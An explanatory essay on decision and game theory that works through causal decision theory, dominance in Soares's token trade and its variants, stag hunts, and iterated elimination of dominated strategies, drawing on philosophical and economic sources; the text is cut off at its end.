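# How to choose in a game when the other player is also reasoning about you: procedures beyond plain causal decision theory

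## How a causal decision maker chooses, and what a second chooser adds

According to causal decision theory, a rational agent judges each available act by what that act would cause. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it as the prevailing view among theorists who distinguish what an act causes from what it merely indicates. Game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern first put into a general mathematical form in 1944, deals with choices whose results also depend on what other agents choose. Both theories apply when an agent must choose while another agent, with its own aims, is also choosing.

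The word "causal" marks a contrast with evidence. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and it lands heads. That is evidence that the next toss will land heads, although the first toss has no influence on the second. An act can likewise be a sign of something good without doing anything to produce it, and a causal decision maker gives no weight to the sign. (Defenders of a rival view, evidential decision theory, do give it weight. The dispute grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor who has already acted on a forecast of one's choice.)

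### The plain causal procedure

Nate Soares, who studies decision theory with a view to building machines that reason reliably, sets the theory out as a procedure in Minding Our Way's *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*. The procedure works on a causal graph, a diagram whose nodes stand for features of the situation and whose arrows show which features influence which. One node is the agent's own act and another is the payoff. The agent then takes five steps:

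1. Identify the node for one's own act.
2. Identify the available acts.
3. Identify the node for the payoff.
4. For each act in turn, set the act node to that act, overriding whatever would normally determine it, and work out the expected payoff.
5. Take the act with the highest expected payoff.

The expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Step 4 makes the procedure causal, because setting the act node changes only what lies downstream of it in the graph. The agent's beliefs about everything else are the same for every option.

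Soares illustrates this with a fortune teller who reads palms accurately. A client might be tempted to pay for surgery to improve the palm, because nine out of ten people with a good fortune do well in life. In Soares's simple model, the client's destiny is equally likely to be good or bad. The fortune is always good after surgery and otherwise matches the destiny. A good destiny pays $100, a bad one pays $10, and the surgery costs $10.

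| | Destiny good (probability ½) | Destiny bad (probability ½) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | $90 | $0 | $45 |
| No surgery | $100 | $10 | $55 |

The client should keep the palm and the $10. Surgery changes the fortune, but no arrow runs from the fortune to the destiny, so the probability of a good destiny is ½ in both rows. The nine-in-ten figure comes from people whose palms nobody had altered, so it doesn't show what altering one would do. This assumes that changing a palm leaves the destiny alone, which Soares says is the first thing to check. If it does, then for any probability d of a good destiny, the expected payoff is 90d dollars with surgery and 90d + 10 without it, and the difference is always the $10 price of the operation.

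### Lewis's formula

The philosopher David Lewis gave the same idea a general form in *Causal decision theory* (1981). The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A),

where the sum runs over every K. U measures how much the agent wants a result (in the palm example dollars stood in for it), and P is the agent's probability. Each K is what Lewis calls a dependency hypothesis: a complete account, as detailed as it can be, of which things that matter to the agent the present act would affect, and in what way, and which it would leave alone. One can think of a K as a list with an entry for every option, of the form "if I did this, that would result". Exactly one such list is true. The agent does not know which, and has no power to change which.

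The palm example has two lists. On one, surgery would lead to $90 and no surgery to $100, and on the other, surgery would lead to $0 and no surgery to $10. Lewis's formula again gives $45 for surgery and $55 for no surgery.

Why Lewis needs something as elaborate as a list becomes clearer from a bad argument that Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, takes apart. A student reasons that if she is going to pass her exam, studying is a waste of effort, and that if she is going to fail, studying is a waste too, so she may as well not study. The trouble is that she treats passing as a settled fact when it partly depends on what she does. Schwarz supposes that her chance of passing is 90% if she studies and 20% if she does not. One set of dependency hypotheses that fits those figures, with Schwarz's utilities for the four outcomes, looks like this:

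| Dependency hypothesis | Probability | Utility if she studies | Utility if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pass either way | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| She would pass only by studying | 0.7 | 1 | −2 |
| She would fail either way | 0.1 | −8 | −2 |
| Expected utility | | 0.1 | −0.6 |

Studying is the better choice because of the middle row, which the student's argument left out. The states in a decision must be things that the act does not influence, so they should describe how passing depends on studying rather than whether the student passes.

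There may sometimes be no fact about what would result from an act. If nobody tosses a coin, it is at least doubtful that it would have landed heads, and equally doubtful that it would have landed tails. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, J. Dmitri Gallow shows how this causes trouble for a theory that relies on such facts. Suppose an agent is offered a $1 bet on the coin at a price of $100, and gives zero probability both to "I would lose $99" and to "I would lose $100". According to the theory, the bet is then worth zero to the agent, who may as well accept it. On Gallow's reading, Lewis avoids this by putting chances into the list, as in "if I did this, the chances of the various results would be such and such". Brian Skyrms, another founder of the theory, described K as a full specification of the factors outside the agent's influence. Gallow proves that the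 two versions agree under certain assumptions about chance and evidence. Skyrms's version is easier to apply to games, because another player's simultaneous choice is one of those factors.

### The vocabulary of games

A game, in the technical sense, is a situation in which two or more agents, called players, each choose among their options, and the result for each player depends on what all of them choose. A payoff table has a row for each option of one player and a column for each option of the other. Each cell lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's. In an example from Schwarz, two friends, here called Ann and Bob, want to meet at a party but cannot contact each other. There are two parties, and party A is the better one. Either friend will go home if they don't find the other.

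| | Bob goes to A | Bob goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Ann goes to B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

For Ann, this is a decision problem like the earlier ones. Bob's choice has the role that destiny had in the palm example, and each of his options gives her one dependency hypothesis. She still needs a belief about the other player, meaning a probability for each of Bob's options. If she thinks he will go to B with probability q, her expected payoff is 3(1 − q) from party A and 2q from party B. An option with the highest expected payoff given a belief is a best reply to that belief, so Ann's best reply is A when q is below 0.6, B when q is above 0.6, and either one when q is exactly 0.6. With more than two players, Ann needs a probability for each combination of the others' options, but she calculates expected payoffs in the same way.

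A player may also leave the choice to chance. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can predict will lose, which is a reason to choose between heads and tails at random. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's options. Theorists disagree about what these probabilities mean, and *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) describes two interpretations. In the first, the player really does randomize, for example by rolling a die. In the second, the player picks a definite option, and the probabilities describe how uncertain the opponents are about which one. If Ann is playing against Bob, the second interpretation makes Bob's mixed strategy the same probability distribution as Ann's belief about what he will do.

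Nothing so far requires a new theory of choice, and some theorists hold that games never will. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote in 1996 that other agents' acts, like natural disasters, are "just facts about an uncertain world". Schwarz likewise holds that a player should maximize expected utility as in any other decision. The difficulty with games is how Ann should arrive at the number q.

### A belief about someone who is forecasting you

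Probabilities are easy to estimate, at least in principle, when the danger comes from rocks or snakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a traveller who can cross a river by any of three bridges. The first is safe, the second lies under a cliff from which rocks fall, and the third is full of cobras. After watching for a while, the traveller might put the risk of death at 10% on the second bridge and 20% on the third. The rocks and cobras don't respond to being watched, so the traveller can put these probabilities straight into the formula.

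The problem changes if the traveller is a fugitive and an armed pursuer on the far bank must guess which bridge to guard. The safe bridge seems the obvious choice, which also makes it the obvious place for the pursuer to wait. That gives the fugitive a reason to choose the bridge with the rocks, but the pursuer can follow the same reasoning. Any reason for choosing a bridge is also a reason for expecting the fugitive there. The risk at each bridge now depends on the pursuer's forecast of the fugitive's choice, which depends in turn on what the pursuer thinks the fugitive expects.

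This regress can arise even without a conflict of interests. Ann should go to party B only if she is more than 60% confident that Bob will. Bob's payoffs mirror hers, so he will go to B only if he is more than 60% confident that she will. To predict what Bob will do, Ann therefore has to estimate how confident he is about her, which depends on how confident he thinks she is about him, and so on without end. Assigning each party a probability of one half does not end the regress. If Ann does this because she has no information about Bob, she has to suppose that Bob, who is in the same position, does the same. But then his best reply is party A, so her estimate of one half was wrong. The economist John Harsanyi, who in 1967 proposed a way of modelling such chains of belief, spoke of an "infinite regress of reciprocal expectations".

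The payoff table shows what each player wants, but not how probable the other player's choices are. Schwarz notes that game theorists generally don't assign probabilities to the columns. They hope to work out what the other player will do from that player's payoffs and the assumption that the player is rational. Calculating expected utilities doesn't settle how much can be predicted this way.

The regress arises mainly in games where the players choose simultaneously, meaning that neither knows the other's choice when making their own. If Bob decides an hour after Ann without learning what she did, their choices still count as simultaneous. If he does learn it, her act becomes one of the causes of his, and step 4 of the procedure can trace the effect through him to her payoff. The subject here includes repeated simultaneous games, but not games in which players take turns and watch one another,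 which raise problems of their own. In a repeated game, each player has a record of how the other has played and can use it to forecast the next round, much as the traveller used the record of falling rocks, except that the other player may be keeping a record too.

Soares mentions the regress only in passing. Game theorists, Soares notes, usually assume that the opponent also uses something like causal decision theory (CDT), and they have methods for finding at least one Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. Soares says this requires both players to use "a modified version of the CDT procedure". Most situations with several agents call for this more complicated reasoning. Soares's token trade does not, because each of the two players chooses whether to give the other a token or keep it, and does better by keeping it whatever the other does.

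The remark doesn't specify what the modification is or which games need it. It is consistent with Stalnaker and Schwarz if the modification changes only the belief used in step 4. A player would first have to model how the other decides, then calculate and compare expected payoffs as before. In some games, though, the players reason so similarly that each one's choice is strong evidence about the other's. Some theorists want to change step 4 itself for these games, because it holds the other player's choice constant while varying one's own.

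## First check: is one option better whatever the other player does?

Before forecasting what the other player will do, it helps to check whether any forecast could change the choice. In some games, such as Soares's token trade, none could, so the player can skip forecasting. Two lines of arithmetic show why this is true of the token trade.

### The token trade

A red player and a green player sit in separate rooms. The red player starts with a green token and the green player with a red one. Without communicating, each decides whether to give their token to the organizer, who passes it to the other player. Both then cash in whatever they hold. A token pays a player $200 if it matches their colour and $100 if it doesn't, so each starts with the token that the other values more.

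| | Green player gives | Green player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Red player gives | $200, $200 | $0, $300 |
| Red player keeps | $300, $0 | $100, $100 |

The red player's payoff comes first in each cell. A lone keeper gets $300 by cashing both tokens.

Soares designed the game as a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a prosecutor invites two isolated prisoners to confess. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a trading version that is even closer to Soares's. Bill has a blue cap but prefers red, Rose has a red cap but prefers blue, and each can keep their cap or give it away. Each player values the cap they start with at V and the other cap at kV, where k is greater than 1. Both get V if both keep their caps, and both get kV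 if they exchange. If only one gives, the giver gets nothing and the keeper gets V + kV. The token trade is the case where V is $100 and k is 2.

Now let p be the probability that the red player assigns to the green player giving. The plain causal procedure gives these expected payoffs:

- Giving: 200p + 0(1 − p) = 200p
- Keeping: 300p + 100(1 − p) = 200p + 100

Keeping is $100 better at every value of p, because giving away the green token always costs the red player the $100 it would have fetched and doesn't affect whether the red token arrives.

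### What the player can skip

Soares openly leaves out how the red player arrived at the probability p, the regress of forecasts about forecasts, and the equilibrium calculation that usually stops that regress. These would be serious omissions in an ordinary game. They don't matter here because the missing work could only supply a value for p, and the red player would keep the token whatever that value was.

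The player can choose without knowing any probabilities, by comparing the two rows one column at a time: $300 is more than $200, and $100 is more than nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument for defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma requires only that each player knows their own payoffs. It doesn't need the assumptions game theorists normally make, that all the players are rational, know this about each other, and know each other's payoffs. The argument therefore holds even if the green player is confused, spiteful or tossing a coin.

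An option is strictly dominant if it gives a higher payoff than every alternative whatever the other players do. An option is strictly dominated if some alternative, possibly a random mixture of options, always gives a higher payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the epistemic foundations of game theory gives two results that explain why dominance can settle the choice. First, an option is strictly dominated exactly when no belief about the other players would make it a best reply, so in the token trade no belief could justify giving. When an option is not strictly dominated, some belief would justify it, and the player has to ask whether that belief is reasonable. Second, a strictly dominated option stays dominated when the player learns more about what the others might do. If a guard offered to reveal the green player's choice for a dollar, the red player should decline,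 because the answer could not change the red player's best choice.

### A good choice with a poor result

If both players reason this way, each leaves with $100. Had both given, each would have left with $200.

Minding Our Way presents the classic response, which is that the game is designed to forbid coordination. Players who can coordinate, or who expect to play again, can and do get more than $100. Soares doesn't object much to this response but finds it unsatisfactory. Causal decision theorists willingly accept failing to cooperate in a single play, Soares writes, but that failure is still an unwelcome consequence of their theory.

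The response is a little imprecise, because the players fail to exchange for lack of a way to bind themselves, not because they are in separate rooms. Suppose they meet beforehand and promise each other to give. Once they are back in their rooms, the payoffs are the same as before, and each still gains $100 by breaking the promise. Each would pay up to $100 for an enforceable contract to exchange tokens. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz reads Thomas Hobbes as making, in effect, the same case for the state: it is in everyone's interest to set up a system of punishment that turns Prisoner's Dilemmas into games with better results. Schwarz's own example is doping in sport. Steroids give an athlete an advantage whether or not the competitors take them, so if the risk of detection is low, everyone takes them, though everyone would prefer a sport in which nobody did.

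In *Why all the fuss?*, the economist Binmore (2015) calls the analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma trivial and the attempts to refute it fallacious. One argument he rejects is "suppose everybody behaved like that?", which he first heard from his mother and later found in Spinoza and Kant. He answers that he is not everybody, and that if his behaviour won't affect what other people do, it doesn't matter how bad things would be if they all did the same. The philosopher Gauthier (2015), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Prisoner's Dilemma*, denies that defecting is the rational choice. He has advocated constrained maximization, the policy of cooperating if the other player would cooperate in return and defecting otherwise. To follow it, a player must be able to tell how the other would respond, which two people in sealed rooms cannot do.

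Binmore has the better case when the players' choices are independent. The red player chooses only between two rows of the table, and giving leaves red $100 poorer than keeping, whatever the green player does. Red cannot choose between a world where both have $200 and one where both have $100. Soares concedes this, and advises anyone who meets a causal decision maker in the token trade to keep the token. Two habitual givers would still do better than two habitual keepers, which is a reason to want both players to have the habit of giving. But it is a reason for one player to give only if that player's choice is tied to the other's. Soares's complaint is about such a case, the mirror token trade, in which a player faces an exact copy of themselves.

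### When it is safe to stop

A player can stop at this check, without any model of the opponent, if four conditions hold:

- One option is strictly better than every alternative, whatever the other player does.
- The payoff table includes everything the player cares about.
- The players play only once.
- The other player's choice does not depend on one's own.

Small changes to the token trade are enough to break each of them.

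Suppose the organizer pays a lone keeper $200 instead of $300. Keeping now pays 200p + 100(1 − p) = 100 + 100p, which is still at least as good as giving at every p, but its advantage is 100(1 − p), which vanishes when p is 1. Game theorists call this weak dominance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that defecting still seems rational in such a game, and a player with any doubt that the other will give has reason to agree. A player who is certain of receiving the token has no reason to prefer keeping, so the argument for keeping now requires at least a little doubt about the other player.

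Extra options can also remove the dominance. Suppose either player can walk away, which leaves both with $140. Keeping is still the best reply to a giver because it pays $300, but against a keeper it pays only $100, so walking away is better. If the red player is sure that the green player will not walk away, and p is the probability that the green player gives, keeping pays an average of 100 + 200p dollars. This beats $140 only when p is above 1/5. The encyclopedia calls such a game an "optional" Prisoner's Dilemma.

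The table lists only money, and people care about other things. In the essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that the usual way of picturing the dilemma is fake, because readers who feel for the other prisoner, or who dislike exploiting someone who has cooperated, do not have the preferences that the table assigns to them. Suppose the red player values each dollar that goes to the green player at a fraction *a* of a dollar. Giving always costs the red player $100 and always brings the green player an extra $200, so it is better whenever 200*a* is more than 100, that is, whenever *a* is above ½. In that case the check still settles the choice, but now in favor of giving, which is strictly dominant.

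A dislike of exploiting others, by contrast, can leave neither option dominant. Suppose the red player would feel as bad about taking a giver's token for nothing as about losing $150. Keeping while the green player gives is then worth $150 to the red player, less than the $200 from an exchange, but keeping when both players keep is still worth $100. The red player's better option now depends on what the green player does, so the red player needs to know what the green player is likely to do.

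Repeating the game doesn't change the payoffs in each round, but it means that a choice in one round can affect what the other player does later. Suppose the trade takes place ten times, and the green player gives until the red player keeps, then keeps in every later round. A red player who always keeps gets $300 once and $100 nine times, for a total of $1,200. One who always gives gets $2,000, and one who gives nine times and then keeps gets $2,100. Keeping always pays $100 more in the current round, but keeping for the first time before the last round also ends the green player's giving, which loses the red player more than $100 in later rounds.

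If both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds, a well-known argument works backwards from the last one. The tenth round is an ordinary token trade, so both will keep. Nothing done in the ninth round can change that, so both will keep in the ninth, and so on back to the first. This requires much more than applying dominance ten times, because a player can rely on their own payoffs alone only in the last round. In the ninth, the red player must already be confident that the green player will keep in the tenth whatever happens, and in earlier rounds must be confident about the green player's confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a slight chance of the other player following some different strategy could make it rational to cooperate early on.

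The backward argument cannot start without a fixed last round. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability d, and the green player follows the same unforgiving strategy as before. Always giving then has an expected total of 200/(1 − d), and always keeping has 300 + 100d/(1 − d). Giving is at least as good once d reaches ½. A player in the token trade who has an even chance of meeting the same partner again after each round therefore cannot decide from the one-round payoff table alone.

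The student's argument against studying broke the last condition, that the other's choice does not depend on one's own. If the green player watches the red player's choice and then copies it, giving pays the red player $200 and keeping pays $100. David Hume described a similar dilemma between two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Each could use the other's help, but the farmer who would have to help first expects nothing in return, so both harvest alone and lose part of the crop. The first farmer makes the same decision as a player in the token trade, but only by forecasting how the neighbour would respond. If the neighbour repaid favours, helping would be the better choice.

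In Hume's case one choice influences the other, but theorists disagree about cases where one choice is only evidence of the other. The result that no belief can justify a strictly dominated option holds only for players who believe that the others' choices do not depend on their own, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Ann may have reason to cooperate if she believes that Bob will match whatever she does. A causal decision theorist will ask what makes him match her. According to the encyclopedia's entry on causal decision theory, she should still defect if she has no influence on him, even when the two are psychological twins.

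### The $150 token trade

Changing one payoff is enough to make the forecast matter. Suppose the organizer charges a $150 fee to anyone who cashes two tokens, so a lone keeper ends up with $150 instead of $300. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | Green player gives | Green player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Red player gives | $200, $200 | $0, $150 |
| Red player keeps | $150, $0 | $100, $100 |

Giving still yields 200p. Keeping now yields 150p + 100(1 − p) = 100 + 50p. So giving is better when 150p > 100, which means p > 2/3.

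| p | Giving (both games) | Keeping in the token trade | Keeping in the $150 token trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| 1/2 | $100 | $200 | $125 |
| 2/3 | $133 | $233 | $133 |
| 1 | $200 | $300 | $150 |

More generally, if a lone keeper gets T dollars, keeping is better than giving by 100 − (300 − T)p dollars. When T is 300, p has no effect. When T is between 200 and 300, p affects how much better keeping is, but keeping is always better. When T is below 200, keeping is better only if p is less than 100/(300 − T).

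Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave to hunt hare alone for a smaller, safer reward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics consider it a better model of cooperation than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperation in it is difficult but not hopeless. It also fits Binmore's concession that what everybody else is doing can sometimes be a very good reason to do the same. A red player who is confident that the green player will give should give too, purely out of self-interest.

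The red player still needs a reason to be confident. Two rules of thumb would settle the choice without one, but neither is convincing here. Under the principle of indifference, the green player's options are equally likely, and at p = ½ keeping wins by $125 to $100. Under the maximin rule, the red player chooses the option whose worst result is better, which is also keeping, since $100 is better than nothing. But maximin suits games in which the opponent gains whatever one loses, and in this game a green player who means to give is better off if the red player gives as well. Indifference has the same fault as when Ann and Bob were choosing between parties. A green player who reasoned the same way would keep the token, so the red player's p should have been close to zero. Keeping is still the right reply to that revised forecast, but two players who reason this way give up $100 each only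 because neither began with any information about the other.

The green player faces the same 2/3 threshold, so the regress that the token trade avoided returns. Sometimes a player can work out p from the other player's payoffs. If the organizer charged only the red player the fee, the green player would still have a dominant option. A red player who knew this and trusted the green player to be rational could then set p to zero and keep the token. When both face the fee, neither can rule out any of the other's options.

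## Ruling out what a rational player would never do

Suppose the organizer of the token trade charges the red player $250 for cashing two tokens and charges the green player nothing. A red player who keeps while the green player gives now ends up with $50.

| | Green player gives | Green player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Red player gives | $200, $200 | $0, $300 |
| Red player keeps | $50, $0 | $100, $100 |

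Giving is worth 200p to the red player and keeping is worth 100 − 50p, so red should give if p is above 0.4. Red has no dominant option and therefore needs a value for p. The green player does better by keeping, whatever red does, and the only question is how much green's payoffs should affect the value red chooses for p.

### Whether a game calls for anything more

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, held that a player needs only personal probabilities for what the opponent will do. They argued that the player can ignore all other opinions in a game played once. Suppose red has watched green make this same trade with ten strangers and give nine times. Even if red doesn't know why, with p at 0.9, giving is worth $180 and keeping $55. If red kept because a theory assumed a rational opponent, red would earn $125 less on average.

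On this view, some of game theory's standard distinctions matter little, such as whether there are two players or many, or whether one player's gain is always the other's loss, because the player averages payoffs over probabilities in every case. Whether the game is repeated matters more than game theorists had usually allowed. Kadane and Larkey also complained that the search for "solution concepts", rules that pick out the reasonable outcomes of a game, tends to blur the difference between how people should play and how they do.

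Harsanyi (1982) replied that they were ignoring the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. The objection is strongest when a player has no record of the other's past choices. A red player who has never met green, and so sets p at ½, expects $100 from giving and $75 from keeping. Red therefore gives and, if green is rational, leaves with nothing. Red could have avoided this by looking at green's payoffs in the table. Harsanyi added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect each other to be completely rational.

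Both cases are good, and they are compatible, because green's past behaviour and green's payoffs are two kinds of evidence about what green will do. *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (Stalnaker, 1996) takes a similar position and denies that games call for a special concept of rationality. For Stalnaker, another agent's payoffs matter only because, combined with beliefs about that agent's rationality, they help to predict what the agent will do. A recent textbook, *From Decision Theory to Game Theory* (2025), likewise treats each game as a collection of one-person decision problems.

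The step to add before the plain causal procedure is working out which forecasts are compatible with the other player's being rational.

### Elimination in rounds

Game theorists carry out this step by iterated elimination of strictly dominated options:

1. For each player, delete every strictly dominated option.
2. Look at the smaller table that remains. Some options that were not dominated before may be dominated now, because the columns or rows in which they did well have gone. Delete those too.
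3. Continue until a round deletes nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the procedure to a game with three options for each player. The options are renamed here, but the payoffs are the encyclopedia's, with Ann's listed first.

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Centre | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: Middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Ann: Bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

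In the first round, Ann can't delete anything, because Top is her best reply to Left, Middle is her best reply to Centre, and Bottom is her best reply to Right. Bob can delete Right because it always gives him 0, while Left gives him 3, 1 or 4.

In the second round, the Right column is gone, and it was Ann's only reason to choose Bottom. In both remaining columns, Bottom gives her 0 while Top and Middle each give her at least 1, so she deletes Bottom.

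The third round deletes nothing, because every remaining option is still best against something the other player might do. Top is best against Left, and Middle is best against Centre. Each of Bob's two options is likewise best against one of his opponent's. The procedure stops with two options for each player and four possible outcomes.

Each round of deletion requires another layer of belief. Bob needs to know only his own payoffs to delete Right. To delete Bottom, Ann must also know Bob's payoffs and believe that he is rational. She doesn't have to be certain that he is, because Bottom is a best reply only if she puts the probability of Right at 4/11 or higher. She can therefore reject Bottom even if she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that Bob will play Right by mistake.

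Now suppose Ann gets 4 instead of 1 when she chooses Top and Bob chooses Centre. Bob still deletes Right first. Top now gives Ann more than Middle in both remaining columns, so she deletes Middle along with Bottom. In the third round, Bob would get 3 from Left and 1 from Centre, so he deletes Centre, which leaves one outcome. To delete Centre, Bob must believe that Ann is rational and that she believes he is rational.

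Players can reason about each other's beliefs without end, but in a finite game they eventually run out of options to delete. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (Alon, Rudov and Yariv, 2021) gives a maximum of four rounds of deletion when each player has three options, and eighteen when each has ten, if the players compare only single options. It also notes that the order of deletion makes no difference in a finite game.

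### Which options survive

When a player's own choice has no link to the others' choices, an option is strictly dominated exactly when no belief about what the others will do makes it a best reply. Because of this lemma, which came up with the token trade, elimination neither deletes options that a sensible player might choose nor keeps options that no sensible player would.

One half of the lemma is obvious, because an alternative that is always worth more is also worth more on average, whatever the probabilities. The other half is more surprising, and it is the reason for counting random mixtures of options as possible dominators. In the example of the friends choosing between two parties, meeting at A is worth 3 to Ann, meeting at B is worth 2, and missing Bob is worth 0. Suppose that Ann, but not Bob, can also stay at home with a book, which is worth 1 to her. Neither party dominates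 staying at home, since either could leave her with 0. But staying at home is never her best reply. If Bob goes to B with probability q, party A is worth 3(1 − q) to her and party B is worth 2q, and the better of the two is always worth at least 1.2. The lemma therefore implies that some mixture dominates staying at home. One such mixture is going to A with probability 0.4 and to B with probability 0.6, which gives Ann an expected 1.2 wherever Bob goes. If staying at home were worth 1.5, it would be a best reply for any q between 0.5 and 0.75, and no mixture would dominate it.

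Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently turned this reasoning into a theory of what rationality implies in games. They called the options it permits rationalizable. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, explain the idea in steps. An option is justifiable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other player will do. It is rationalizable if a belief that justifies it gives positive probability only to the other player's justifiable options, which must themselves be best replies to beliefs of the same kind, and so on.

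The theorem that connects this definition to elimination concerns common belief in rationality: everyone believes that all the players are rational, believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which credits the modern version to Brandenburger and Dekel and to Tan and Werlang, the theorem has two parts:

- If all the players are rational and there is common belief in rationality, each chooses an option that survives iterated elimination.
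- For any game, there is some set of beliefs, compatible with common belief in rationality, under which rational players could choose any of the surviving options.

The proof of the first part goes round by round. A rational player never takes an option deleted in round one. A rational player who also believes the other player is rational gives the other's deleted options zero probability, and so never takes an option deleted in round two. Each further level of belief in rationality rules out the options deleted in the next round. For the second part, the lemma implies that every surviving option is a best reply to some belief about the other player's surviving options. Each of those options is in turn a best reply to some belief about surviving options, so the chain of justifications never has to use a deleted option.

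The theorem identifies all the choices that rational players might make, but particular players may have beliefs that rule out many of them. If Ann is certain that Bob will choose Left, Bob is certain that Ann will choose Top, and each is certain of the other's belief, then Top and Left is the only outcome they can reach. But they must get those certainties from something other than their rationality.

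With three or more players, the limit also depends on whether a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated. In a game that the encyclopedia takes from Brandenburger and Friedenberg, Ann chooses up or down, Bob chooses left or right, and Charles has three options. The first pays him 3 if Ann goes up, the second pays him 2 if the others choose up and left or down and right, and the third pays him 3 if Ann goes down. Each option pays him nothing otherwise. If Charles thinks the two pairs that pay under the second option are equally likely and rules out the rest, that option is worth 2 to him and the others 1.5 each. If he must treat Ann's and Bob's choices as statistically independent, the second option is never best. If *a* is the probability of Ann's more likely choice, the option that pays 3 for that choice is worth 3*a* to him, and the second option is worth at most 2*a*.

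Bernheim's and Pearce's original definition requires independence, so it excludes the second option. Stalnaker thinks this requirement confuses causes with evidence. Ann's choice has no influence on Bob's, but Charles might still learn something about Bob from her choice, for instance if Ann and Bob had the same teacher. A causal decision maker can accept this, since Charles's act affects neither of them.

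A more practical limitation is that "belief" in the theorem means certainty. Ann could reject Bottom even with considerable doubt about Bob, but in other games a small doubt can change what she should do. Suppose she gains $10 by relying on Bob if he takes his dominant option, loses $1,000 if he doesn't, and can decline at no cost. Eliminating Bob's dominated option leaves relying on him as her only option. Yet she should rely on him only if she puts the chance of a slip below 10/1,010, or just under 1%, and few people deserve that much confidence. When an error would cost this much, Ann should follow Kadane and Larkey and put her actual probability into the formula, treating Bob's rationality as strong evidence, not proof, of what he will do.

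### How often elimination settles a game

Elimination often works in the smallest games. Suppose Ann and Bob each have two options and the payoffs are drawn at random. Against each of Bob's options, Ann's first option is as likely as her second to pay more. Half the time, the same option pays more in both cases, which makes it dominant. Bob also has a dominant option half the time, independently of Ann. So in half of these games Ann doesn't need to predict Bob. In a quarter, she has no dominant option but can predict Bob because he has one. In the last quarter, neither player has a dominant option, so elimination removes nothing.

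Elimination therefore reduces three-quarters of random 2-by-2 games to a single outcome. Game theorists call such games dominance solvable. Alon and colleagues calculated what happens in larger games, assuming that every ranking of a player's options is equally likely against each option of the other player. If one player has two options and the other has n, the probability that the game is dominance solvable is

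(1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 1)) / (2ⁿ⁻¹ × n!).

The player with n options can, on average, reduce them in the first round to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

| Options of the second player (the first has two) | Chance that the game is dominance solvable | Second player's options left after round one, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 49% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 35% | 2.9 |
| 50 | 16% | 4.5 |

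In these lopsided games, elimination is useful even when it leaves more than one option. A player who starts with fifty options and has four or five left has a much easier choice. Elimination can remove this many because an option only has to beat another in both columns to dominate it, and each of the fifty has many others that might dominate it.

Elimination achieves very little when both players have many options. In a 10-by-10 game, one option must beat another in ten separate comparisons to dominate it, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening if payoffs are random. Across all pairs of options for both players, the chance that either player can delete anything in the first round is less than 18%, and if neither can, the procedure ends. Alon and colleagues simulated a million games of each size and found that fewer than 5% were dominance solvable once each player had seven options.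 With ten options each, the few solvable games took more than seven rounds on average. These figures count only cases where a single option dominates another, but simulations that also allowed random mixtures of options to dominate gave similar results.

Alon and colleagues also checked several families of games with the kinds of structure that real games often have, including games of pure common interest and games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Almost all were solvable even less often than random games. The exception was games in which a higher choice by one player gives the other a reason to choose higher too, and even there, fewer than 2% were solvable when each player had eight options. The 86 three-option games they took from laboratory experiments were also solvable less often than random games of the same size, perhaps because experimenters have little reason to study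 games with obvious answers. Economists who design auctions and voting rules do have a reason to want obvious answers, and sometimes build a dominance-solvable game on purpose.

A game that elimination can solve may still be too hard for the people playing it. Fudenberg and Liang collected data from online players of random 3-by-3 games. The players usually made the choice that elimination leads to when it took one or two rounds to find, and did so significantly less often when it took three or more. They were also about twice as likely to choose a dominated option when only a mixture of options dominated it as when a single option did. Anyone who relies on the later rounds is assuming that the opponent can carry them out, and experiments with number-guessing games also give reason to doubt that.

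### Games in which every option survives

Elimination never starts in a quarter of 2-by-2 games, including the $150 token trade, where each player's best reply is to match the other. Red can justify giving by expecting green to give, which green would do if green expected red to give, and so on indefinitely. Keeping can be justified in the same way.

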